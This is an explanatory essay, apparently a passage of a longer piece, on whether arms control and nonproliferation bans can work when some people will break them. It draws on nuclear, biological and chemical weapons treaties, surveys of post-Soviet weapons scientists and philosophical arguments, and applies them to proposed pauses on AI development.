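# Can arms control and nonproliferation succeed when some people are willing to break the rules?

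## What is the argument that bans fail because someone is always willing?

Arms control refers to agreements between states to limit the research, development, production, deployment or use of weapons. Nonproliferation is the part of arms control that tries to stop a weapon, or the technology behind it, from spreading to actors that do not have it. Since the 1960s governments have negotiated treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and biologists have more than once agreed to suspend their own risky experiments. Some researchers, politicians and company heads now want comparable restraint on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals range from slowing development to prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence.

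All these efforts meet the objection that someone will build the thing anyway, which was already common early in the nuclear age. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country physically able to make atomic weapons had yet "resisted the temptation" to do so, as quoted by Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk. Most classified and academic forecasts from 1949 to 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable, according to a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf that Robichaud cites. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar point when he said that "technology happens because it is possible," paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

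### The premises

The objection has four premises and a conclusion, and each depends on a question of fact or definition.

1. Some people are willing to work on a forbidden technology or to supply it. How many have there been, and could anyone have drawn them away?
2. A willing person can find the means. What does a project need besides willing people, and who controls it?
3. The willing can hide their work, or nobody can punish them for it. How much cheating do inspectors, satellites and informants catch, and what follows when they catch it?
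4. One success defeats the ban. Does the first violation bring the whole of the feared harm, or only part of it?
5. So bans are unrealistic. Unrealistic as a way of doing what?

The argument that bans fail because someone is always willing to break them holds only if the same people are willing, equipped and hidden at the same time. Hardly anyone disputes that some people are willing, and the argument is usually persuasive because this is so obvious.

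If *N* groups are willing to break a ban, and each independently has a chance *p* of both finding the means and escaping detection, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In a hypothetical case with a hundred willing groups, that chance is about 10 percent if each group has one chance in a thousand, and above 99 percent if each has one chance in twenty. The result therefore depends heavily on the groups' means and the risk of detection, even when the number of willing groups stays the same. It also changes if the groups' chances are linked. If all hundred need a part that only one factory makes, the factory stops them all by refusing to supply it, although a leak from the factory may equip them all.

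### Who "someone" is

The "someone" in this argument can be an individual, a firm or a state. Any of them can be willing to work on a restricted technology or supply it, but governments have to deal with each by quite different means.

The individuals who might do the work are chemists, engineers or machine-learning researchers, motivated by money, conviction or interest in the problem. Governments can influence them through criminal law, security vetting or offers of other jobs. The rarer the skill, the fewer people a government has to worry about. A draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimates that probably thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the research it would restrict, and describes this number as small enough to help with verification.

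Firms sell the machine parts, chemicals or computer chips, sometimes without asking what the buyer plans to do with them. Export licences, customs checks and fines work on these firms. In AI, firms also build the systems themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent, notes that critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons often raise this difference.

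A state willing to break a ban is harder to stop than individuals or firms, because it can hire the individuals, protect the firms and make their work legal under its own criminal law. No police force has authority over it, but other states can try to dissuade it by offering to defend it, threatening it, cutting off its trade, or showing it that its neighbours are not building the weapon either.

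A measure that works on one willing party may not work on another. An American promise to defend South Korea may persuade it not to build nuclear weapons, but makes no difference to a smuggler of centrifuge parts. A research grant can keep a weapons scientist in civilian work, unless his government orders him back. An export control that would stop a small group may only lead a large state to make the part itself.

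People who make the objection often move between these kinds without noticing. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an earlier essay against halting AI development, warns that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. These are separate problems, because researchers who go underground are breaking a law and have to hide, while a firm that moves abroad may be breaking no law.

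States differ in a similar way. A defector is a party that breaks an agreement it has joined. Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its bomb shows the limits of the treaty's membership. North Korea's bomb is evidence about whether members comply, because North Korea had joined.

### Three treaties and four kinds of agreement

The three treaties that come up most often are agreements between states, which then have to restrain the people and firms under their authority.

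The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), dated 1 July 1968, entered into force in 1970. It divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them to make them. The other members may not make or acquire them. Article III (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) requires those other members to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also bars all members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. A member may withdraw on three months'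 notice. The treaty has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or pass on biological or toxin weapons, and must destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes. Article IV obliges each government to prevent the same acts by anyone on its territory. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties. The convention has no inspectorate, but a member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

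The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 13 January 1993 has been in force since 29 April 1997. It forbids the use, development, production, possession and transfer of chemical weapons, and members must destroy their stocks and the plants that made them. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, checks compliance. Its inspectors monitor listed chemicals that also have lawful uses. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any member that doubts another's compliance can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that the suspected state has no right to refuse.

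"Ban" is a loose term for these agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classifies agreements by the stage at which they restrict a weapon. A ban in this sense forbids making or stockpiling the weapon but leaves the underlying technology available, which describes the biological and chemical weapons conventions well enough. A numerical limit lets states keep the weapon but caps the quantity, as New START did for the American and Russian nuclear arsenals until it expired in February 2026 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

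The NPT is a bargain between unequal parties. Five states keep their nuclear weapons for now and promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, while the others agree not to acquire any and receive access to peaceful nuclear technology.

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to an activity, whether voluntary or legally required. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) outlines one proposal for AI, Plan A of the AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The paper discusses whether such a deal could hold.

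Whether one success defeats a ban depends on these differences. A few extra warheads change very little under a cap of many hundreds, but a secret stock of a weapon that everyone else has destroyed could change a great deal. A five-year pause only has to hold for five years, so a cheater who would need seven years to succeed does not defeat it, although he may gain a head start.

### What would count as success

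The same argument could be made against laws on murder. Some people are willing to kill, any kitchen contains a weapon, some killers hide what they did and escape punishment, and it takes only one successful attempt to kill someone. All of this is true, yet hardly anyone concludes that laws against murder are unrealistic. People ask how many more murders there would be without the laws, the police and the courts.

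Scharre and Lamberth place the success of arms control on a spectrum. Even the cases they count among the most successful, the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons and the limits on nuclear spread, have had violators. If a law succeeded only when nobody broke it, every criminal law would fail, and so would nearly every arms agreement.

A weaker standard is whether violators are few compared with how many there would have been without the ban. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe the world without the treaty, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it worked. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Robichaud considers that surprisingly few, given that two dozen countries keep some capacity to build the bomb. Writers who judge the NPT by whether any new states got the bomb after 1968 consider it a failure.

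A ban can also delay a weapon. Suppose that without a ban the chance of someone building the weapon is 10 percent in any year, and that a ban cuts it to 2 percent. The average wait then grows from ten years to fifty. Somebody eventually succeeds either way, so the two policies are equally bad if any violation counts as failure. But most people would greatly value the extra forty years, especially if they could use them to prepare defences.

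Lastly, a regime (a treaty and the inspections, export controls, sanctions and norms that support it) may reduce the harm a violation does. A project that has to stay small to stay hidden may produce fewer weapons, or less effective ones, and other states may discover it in time to respond.

The comparison with murder has a limit. A society can survive an imperfect law against murder because each murderer kills one person or a few. A sceptic may say that it might not survive even one engineered pandemic or uncontrollable AI. That seems right, and it makes sense to aim for no violations of bans on such technologies. But this doesn't show that an imperfect ban is worse than none. Without a ban, presumably more people would build the technology, and any one of them could cause the same catastrophe. The sceptic would also have to show that the ban stops careful builders but not reckless or hostile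 ones.

### The argument as applied to AI

Sceptics of an AI pause make this argument. For example, the Washington Free Beacon's recent essay *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes both an AI treaty modelled on the NPT and a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of further AI computing power in the United States. It argues against the treaty by citing the NPT's record of five recognised nuclear states at the start and four more since (Robichaud dates Israel's bomb to 1967, before the treaty existed). Its case against the bill is essentially that "unilateral disarmament does not work."

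That sentence applies to a halt by one country, not to one that rivals make together. The essay's treatment of the NPT is also less sweeping than it looks. It credits American power with most of the restraint there has been, on the grounds that allies went without the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them. If so, states that might have been willing became unwilling when their circumstances changed, which is quite different from saying that someone will always build it.

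A stronger version of the argument applies even if no one is reckless or malicious. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours deterrence over a moratorium, argues that the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking or autonomous operation, are the ones armed forces want most, "making reciprocal restraint implausible". It adds that without a way to verify a treaty, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

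In the language of game theory, each government's best outcome is to race alone. After that it prefers that both halt, then that both race, and it likes least to halt alone. A government with those preferences does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports this as the critics' case and disputes that governments must rank the outcomes so.)

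The worry that someone will break a ban is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, for several reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful systems, one of which is Anthropic, the company he heads. AI has ordinary commercial uses that can disguise prohibited work, and digital work is harder to detect than an enrichment plant. Once a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download and run it and nobody can recall it, so a single success may supply everyone. Those who obey the ban also fall behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a slower pace, but it gives this as a reason for having built AI at all, since abstaining might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

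The strongest version of the argument is that a ban on AI would create willing participants, because governments and firms that would rather wait will build out of fear that others are building in secret. This is a more serious claim than that bad people exist, but it also depends more heavily on the premise that builders can hide. A government that races only out of fear has less reason to race the more it can find out about its rival, whereas a fanatic who wants the weapon for its own sake will want it regardless of what he knows about others.

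## How many scientists have been willing, and could they be drawn away?

The argument that bans fail depends on some people being willing to break them, but researchers have rarely tried to count those people. The best evidence comes from Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The Soviet state had employed tens of thousands of specialists in missiles and in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. State funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they began paying these scientists to do civilian research. About a decade later, two American researchers asked Russian scientists whether they would consider going to work in such countries.

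### What Russian scientists said they would do

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes across Russia. Their paper, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), reports that about a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, which at the time meant countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq.

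Of the scientists who had received a Western grant, 12 percent would consider moving, compared with 25 percent of those who had never applied or had applied without success. These figures come from *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of Ball's December 2004 lecture. Half the sample had received a Western grant, so the overall rate should be 18.5 percent, but the summary gives 21 percent. The published numbers therefore support only a rough overall estimate of about a fifth.

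Older scientists, women, and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Past weapons work made no difference. Most respondents felt responsible for how others used their research, and a majority favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad. A later paper on the same 602 people, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that the younger ones were more individualistic about such duties.

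Ball and Gerber's survey misses the core of the nuclear weapons complex because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes. Tikhonov (2001) had come closer to that core in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, which reports surveys in five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. More than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned under $50 a month, but only 14 percent of the experts there wanted to work outside Russia. In the missile enterprises, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex, a blunter admission than Ball and Gerber had asked for. One respondent in the nuclear cities explained, "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

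Saying that one would consider a job is also different from taking it. The scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey had no actual offer to consider, and the jobs they had in mind might have had nothing to do with weapons. The survey could also understate willingness, since a scientist who was thinking of leaving for Iran might not say so on a questionnaire.

The gap between 12 and 25 percent doesn't show that grants changed anyone's mind either, because they weren't awarded at random. The scientists who won them probably already had more Western colleagues and better prospects at home. However, Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness, so the gap can't simply be due to good scientists being more likely both to win grants and to stay. Even so, Western grants may have gone to people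 who were already drawn to the West. A better test would compare the winners with the failed applicants, about 70 people in this sample, but the summary combines the failed applicants with those who never applied. The US State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work.

### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

The main programme was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992. A sister centre in Kiev followed. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how the two centres worked. A team of scientists proposed a civilian project, such as work on anticancer drugs or reactor safety, and their own government had to approve it. American officials then checked the proposal for scientific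 merit and possible military use. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same rocket could carry several warheads. They also wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team.

The centres paid the scientists directly, into personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Congress appropriated $227 million for the centres between 1994 and early 2001. By the end of 2000, American-funded projects had employed about 9,700 senior scientists, and projects from all funders had employed about 21,000. Nobody knew how many senior weapons scientists there had been, but officials at the centres estimated 30,000 to 75,000.

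This was a small part of a larger effort. In 1992 Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme at the Defense Department, mainly to destroy missile launchers and secure nuclear weapons and materials. The department also helped fund the Moscow centre in its early years. By 2003 Congress had authorised more than $6.4 billion for all programmes dealing with former Soviet weapons, according to GAO.

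The Moscow centre kept operating after the crisis it was meant for had passed. According to the ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, it had paid $569.4 million in grants to more than 76,000 scientists by the end of 2017, or about $7,500 each.

The grants paid for only part of the scientists' time. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American projects worked 100 days or less on them, and some worked only a few days. The contracts did not forbid them to spend the rest of the year on other research for their institutes, which in Russia could include nuclear weapons work, and auditors had no right to ask about it. So a grant gave a scientist a reason to stay in his country, but it didn't necessarily stop him from working on weapons.

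Some of the money may even have helped maintain the pool of experts. The US Energy Department ran a similar programme, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined its payments to 6,453 participants. More than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 15 percent were born in 1970 or later, which made them too young to have done much work for the Soviet Union. Officials at ten institutes said the funds helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told the auditors that the programme was no longer relevant, because the economy had recovered and Russian scientists no longer posed a risk.

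These programmes could also reach only the people whose government allowed it. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal to the Moscow centre. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* recounts Russia's announcement in August 2010 that it would leave the centre. The headquarters moved to Kazakhstan in 2015.

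### The exodus that never came

The scientists mostly stayed in Russia or moved to the West. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) points out that there was no mass exodus to "rogue" states, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan had nuclear weapons programmes at the time and presumably needed experts. She adds that official reviews found the re-employment programmes had progressed slowly.

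Supporters of the programmes credited them with the fact that so few scientists were known to have left. In 1998 the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* said the Moscow centre had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home. But the programmes can't be the whole explanation, because many scientists received nothing from them. If there were 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists and the centres had paid 21,000 of them by 2001, between 9,000 and 54,000 had gone unpaid. If a quarter of these were willing to consider a job in Iran or North Korea, the same share as among scientists without Western grants in Ball and Gerber's survey, that would be about 2,000 to 13,000 people. The true number was probably lower, since some had retired or died, but it was still far more than anyone has shown to have gone.

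The grants may well have helped. If they caused the whole difference in the survey, about 2,700 more scientists would have been willing without the 21,000 grants. But something else must have held back the willing scientists who had no grant.

Schweitzer (2000), in *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower*, thought that scientists still at sensitive laboratories were loyal to Russia and to their institutes, and that few would respond to a foreign approach without official permission. Biologists had little wish to work in countries where their field was less advanced. But American journalists reported in 1998 that Iranian recruiters were offering $5,000 a month, around ten times what a senior scientist could earn from a full month on a science centre project. Physicists in Moscow who were repairing video recorders to survive said they had turned down approaches from the Middle East.

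Still, about 4,000 Russian researchers held temporary posts abroad in 1996, and Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. He thought secrets were more likely to leave on short, officially approved trips than through emigration. A case that became public later fits the original fear better. In 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for detonating high explosives. According to one of the agency's member states, he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme.

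Carrigan's own explanation is that demand was low. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They used their own citizens and often sent the first generation abroad to train, usually for the stated purpose of peaceful nuclear energy. South Africa sent young scientists to American and European laboratories in the 1960s. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan finds the same pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s, and later in Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran.

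If she is right, Western programmes were mostly watching the wrong people. They looked for Russian scientists leaving the country, while by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. She recommends that governments tell the IAEA who is going where to study or work. Refusing to train them would be harder to justify, because learning to run a reactor is part of the peaceful nuclear cooperation promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

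Her finding also changes what the survey figures mean for the argument about bans. Ball and Gerber measured willingness to work for a foreign and hostile government. A state that wants a weapon needs its own scientists. They may see the work as a patriotic duty, and the state can pay, flatter or order them to do it. A Russian scientist who would never work for North Korea may be happy to build missiles for Russia. A large country with good universities will therefore nearly always find someone willing, and paying foreign scientists to stay at home won't change that.

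A country's own pool of weapons specialists takes years to build and is often small. Estimates of how many specialists matter vary widely. In the early 1990s, the usual estimate in Washington was that about 500 Russians could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer put the number of concern at 60,000, because most countries already had leaders but lacked people with hands-on experience of particular technical steps. Such skill is hard to learn from documents, and each refusal to help should matter more when fewer people have it.

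Carrigan's pattern comes from states with nuclear programmes, most of which had a decent supply of graduates. A terrorist group or a very poor state has no such supply and would have to recruit from elsewhere. Programmes that pay foreign specialists to stay in their own countries are probably most useful against these weaker recruiters.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A scientist asked to work on a weapon may think refusing is pointless because the employer will hire someone else. Philosophers have discussed this as a question of personal ethics, but it also bears on whether a shortage of willing people can slow a project.

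The best-known case is in Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). Williams describes George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with a wife and small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such warfare. The colleague replies that the job will still exist if George refuses it, and that the man who would get it instead has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

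If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He objected to holding George as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself. He also thought that a theory leaves no room for integrity if it requires George to drop his deepest commitment whenever someone else would do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes this worry, that moral theories alienate people from what they care about most, as central to his work.

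Glover (1975) discussed the general form of the argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He thought most people would be reluctant to take the excuse seriously, but that anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find it very hard to refute. He also distinguished it from a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

Glover answered this second excuse with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as they were the first week. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total, which he called the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's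 *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes on the paper, distinguishes such cases from those with an absolute threshold, such as an election, where one vote usually changes nothing.

Work on a weapon is mostly like the beans, because its completion date can shift by small amounts. If one person leaves a team of ten with a year of work ahead, and the post stays empty for six months, the team loses 6 of its 120 person-months and finishes about 18 days late. In a team of a thousand, the same vacancy would delay the work by about four hours. These delays add up, and if a hundred people left, the team would finish more than two weeks late.

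The divisibility principle doesn't answer the replacement argument by itself. If an equally good substitute starts the next morning, even the four hours disappear. The replacement argument therefore depends heavily on whether such a substitute exists. Williams stipulates that one does, and that he is better at the job than George from the laboratory's point of view.

An employer usually offers a job first to the candidate it most wants, so a replacement is likely to be less good. He may also need months of training or want more money, and a rich state can handle the delay and expense more easily than a small group can. A replacement is less likely to exist at all when the skill is rare, so the replacement argument is usually right about common skills but much weaker for rare ones. If each specialist has a one in five chance of being willing, as in the Russian survey, and they decide independently,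 the chance that nobody will do the work is about 33 percent in a group of five and about one in 70,000 in a group of fifty.

There is a real case for George taking the job, however. If everyone with scruples refuses, the people who remain will be those who worry least about accidents or misuse, and who are perhaps least likely to report a violation. But this argument assumes that George would keep his scruples once he depended on the laboratory for his salary. It also leaves out his influence on others. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover called such effects spirals, meaning that an act that seems to make no difference may still make one by affecting what other people do.

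### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He had started working on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their project. He asked to leave and was gone by the end of the year. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

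His departure had no visible effect on the bomb project. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later. Los Alamos employed thousands of people and could easily absorb the loss of one physicist. The replacement argument was probably correct in his case.

It's less clear that it was correct for all his colleagues together, since many had joined for the same reason and that reason no longer applied. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled that many stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He had little chance to persuade them, or to start a spiral of departures by his example, because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons and to say instead that he was worried about his wife in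 Poland.

Rotblat moved into medical physics and in 1957 helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The replacement argument doesn't account for what scientists do after they leave. Los Alamos could manage without Rotblat, but it is much less obvious that someone else would have done his work at Pugwash if he had stayed in weapons research.

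## When is a willing person or group enough to build the weapon?

Someone in the world is probably willing to take part in almost any dangerous project. If one person can do all the work alone, a ban fails as soon as a single capable person decides to break it. But if the project needs a team with several rare skills, a ban can work even when many people are willing to break it, because they may lack one of the skills or never find each other.

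### When one person is enough

People who take a disastrous step alone may mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which each of several people could do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want the common good, but they judge the consequences separately and some misjudge them. Only one of them has to think the action is a good idea for it to happen, so in effect the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the action happens more often than it should. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) relates it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

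Suppose publishing a discovery would do harm, and each scientist who knows of it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If only one scientist knows, the risk of publication is 10 percent. If ten know, judge independently, and any one of them can publish alone, the risk is 65 percent. If at least five of the ten had to agree, the risk would be less than 0.2 percent. The ten scientists are equally fallible in both cases, but the risk depends on how many of them must agree to publish.

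As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. The principle might also discourage an insider from exposing a secret weapons programme against the wishes of all his colleagues, and bans need insiders who will do this.

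*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers an extreme case in a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object.

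Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the US government had closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. Somebody who disagreed with the ban might have published the secret for what he considered good reasons. Once the secret was out, the government would have had to confiscate all the glass or all the batteries in the country. Even in Bostrom's optimistic scenario, which includes constant surveillance and execution on the spot for possessing the materials, he expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

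Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at the risk of great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". This group doesn't have to be large. If 1,000 people are capable of an attack and each is independently 1 percent likely to be willing, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives a 99.996 percent chance that at least one of them is willing.

Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising extremists. Even if such a programme made each of the 1,000 people ten times less likely to be willing, the chance that at least one was willing would still be 63 percent. That chance would fall to about 10 percent only if the programme made each person a hundred times less likely to be willing.

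Nuclear weapons are much harder to make than in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, and he notes that only states are believed ever to have had them. He regards it as an open question whether some future technology will resemble easy nukes. A weapon could be somewhat harder to make and still devastate a civilisation if each attack killed more people, because fewer attackers would be needed.

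### When the project needs a team

A project that no one can do alone is much less likely to find all the willing people it needs. Suppose a weapon takes ten specialties, with 20 capable people in the world for each, and each person is 1 percent likely to be willing. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the 200 specialists is willing. But the chance that a given specialty has at least one willing person is only 18 percent, and the chance that all ten do is about 4 in 100 million.

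The result changes quickly as people become more willing:

| Chance that each person is willing | Chance that a given specialty has a willing person | Chance that all ten specialties do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 4 in 100 million |
| 5 percent | 64 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 27 percent |
| 20 percent | 99 percent | 89 percent |

The bottom row matches the share of Russian scientists who said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, about a fifth. Specialists' reluctance therefore protects against a project like this only when few are willing. If one in five would do the work, nearly all the protection has to come from control over materials, the difficulty of organising the project and the risk of detection.

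Both calculations assume that each person decides independently, which is often false. A war, a government order or a shared faith can make many specialists willing at the same time. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an event that makes all 200 willing at once. The chance of filling every post is then at least 1 percent, about 250,000 times the figure in the table for independent people. Links between people have the opposite effect on the chance of finding a lone attacker. If 1,000 capable people always felt the same way about an attack, and there was a 1 percent chance that they favoured it, the chance that at least one was willing would also be 1 percent. If they decided independently, it would be almost certain that at least one was willing. States are better than any other actor at making many people willing at once, which is one reason staffing problems rarely stop them.

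The calculation also assumes that the willing people find each other. An illegal group can't advertise openly, so it has to approach specialists privately. If one in five is willing, filling ten posts takes about 50 approaches, and about 40 people refuse. If each person who refuses has even a 5 percent chance of telling the police, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. A government can avoid most of this risk by hiring people for an institute that looks civilian and telling them about the weapon later.

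### Skills that nobody writes down

A group with the right specialists and a full set of instructions can still fail, because instructions leave out some of what builders need to know. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined how much bomb-making depends on this missing knowledge. They define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and so copy and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, perhaps because it can't be done. People learn it through practice or from someone who already has it.

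Iran's uranium enrichment programme had all the materials it needed to make centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines went out of balance and broke apart. Carrigan recounts that the engineers eventually traced the problem to technicians assembling the parts with bare hands. The tiny amounts of sweat and skin left on the parts could unbalance a rotor at high speed. Anyone who had worked in an experienced centrifuge plant would presumably have known to wear gloves.

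The Americans who built the first atomic bomb had underestimated such problems too. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. MacKenzie (1996) reports in *Knowing Machines* that in 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, because practical matters that had looked simple had become research programmes of their own.

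MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this history that if all weapons design stopped and the last designers had nobody to pass their skills to, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. People could still build them again, but copying old designs would not be enough, and they would partly have to reinvent the bomb. If this is right, a ban becomes easier to keep the longer it lasts, because fewer people know how to build the weapon each year.

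Some evidence suggests that documents are less useful without experience. When the United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two test devices failed (Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, *Studies in Intelligence*, 2013). One of the explosions was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. However, the designers had deliberately chosen new materials and techniques, so experienced people might have failed as well.

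A spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the American bomb. The plans helped but left most of the work to be done, and the Soviets still needed four years to build their own bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Bostrom cites a historian's estimate that without espionage the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two.

Dennis estimates that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. He thinks a determined state that lacks this tacit knowledge can still build the weapon, but that its programme will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond.

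### Five biological weapons programmes

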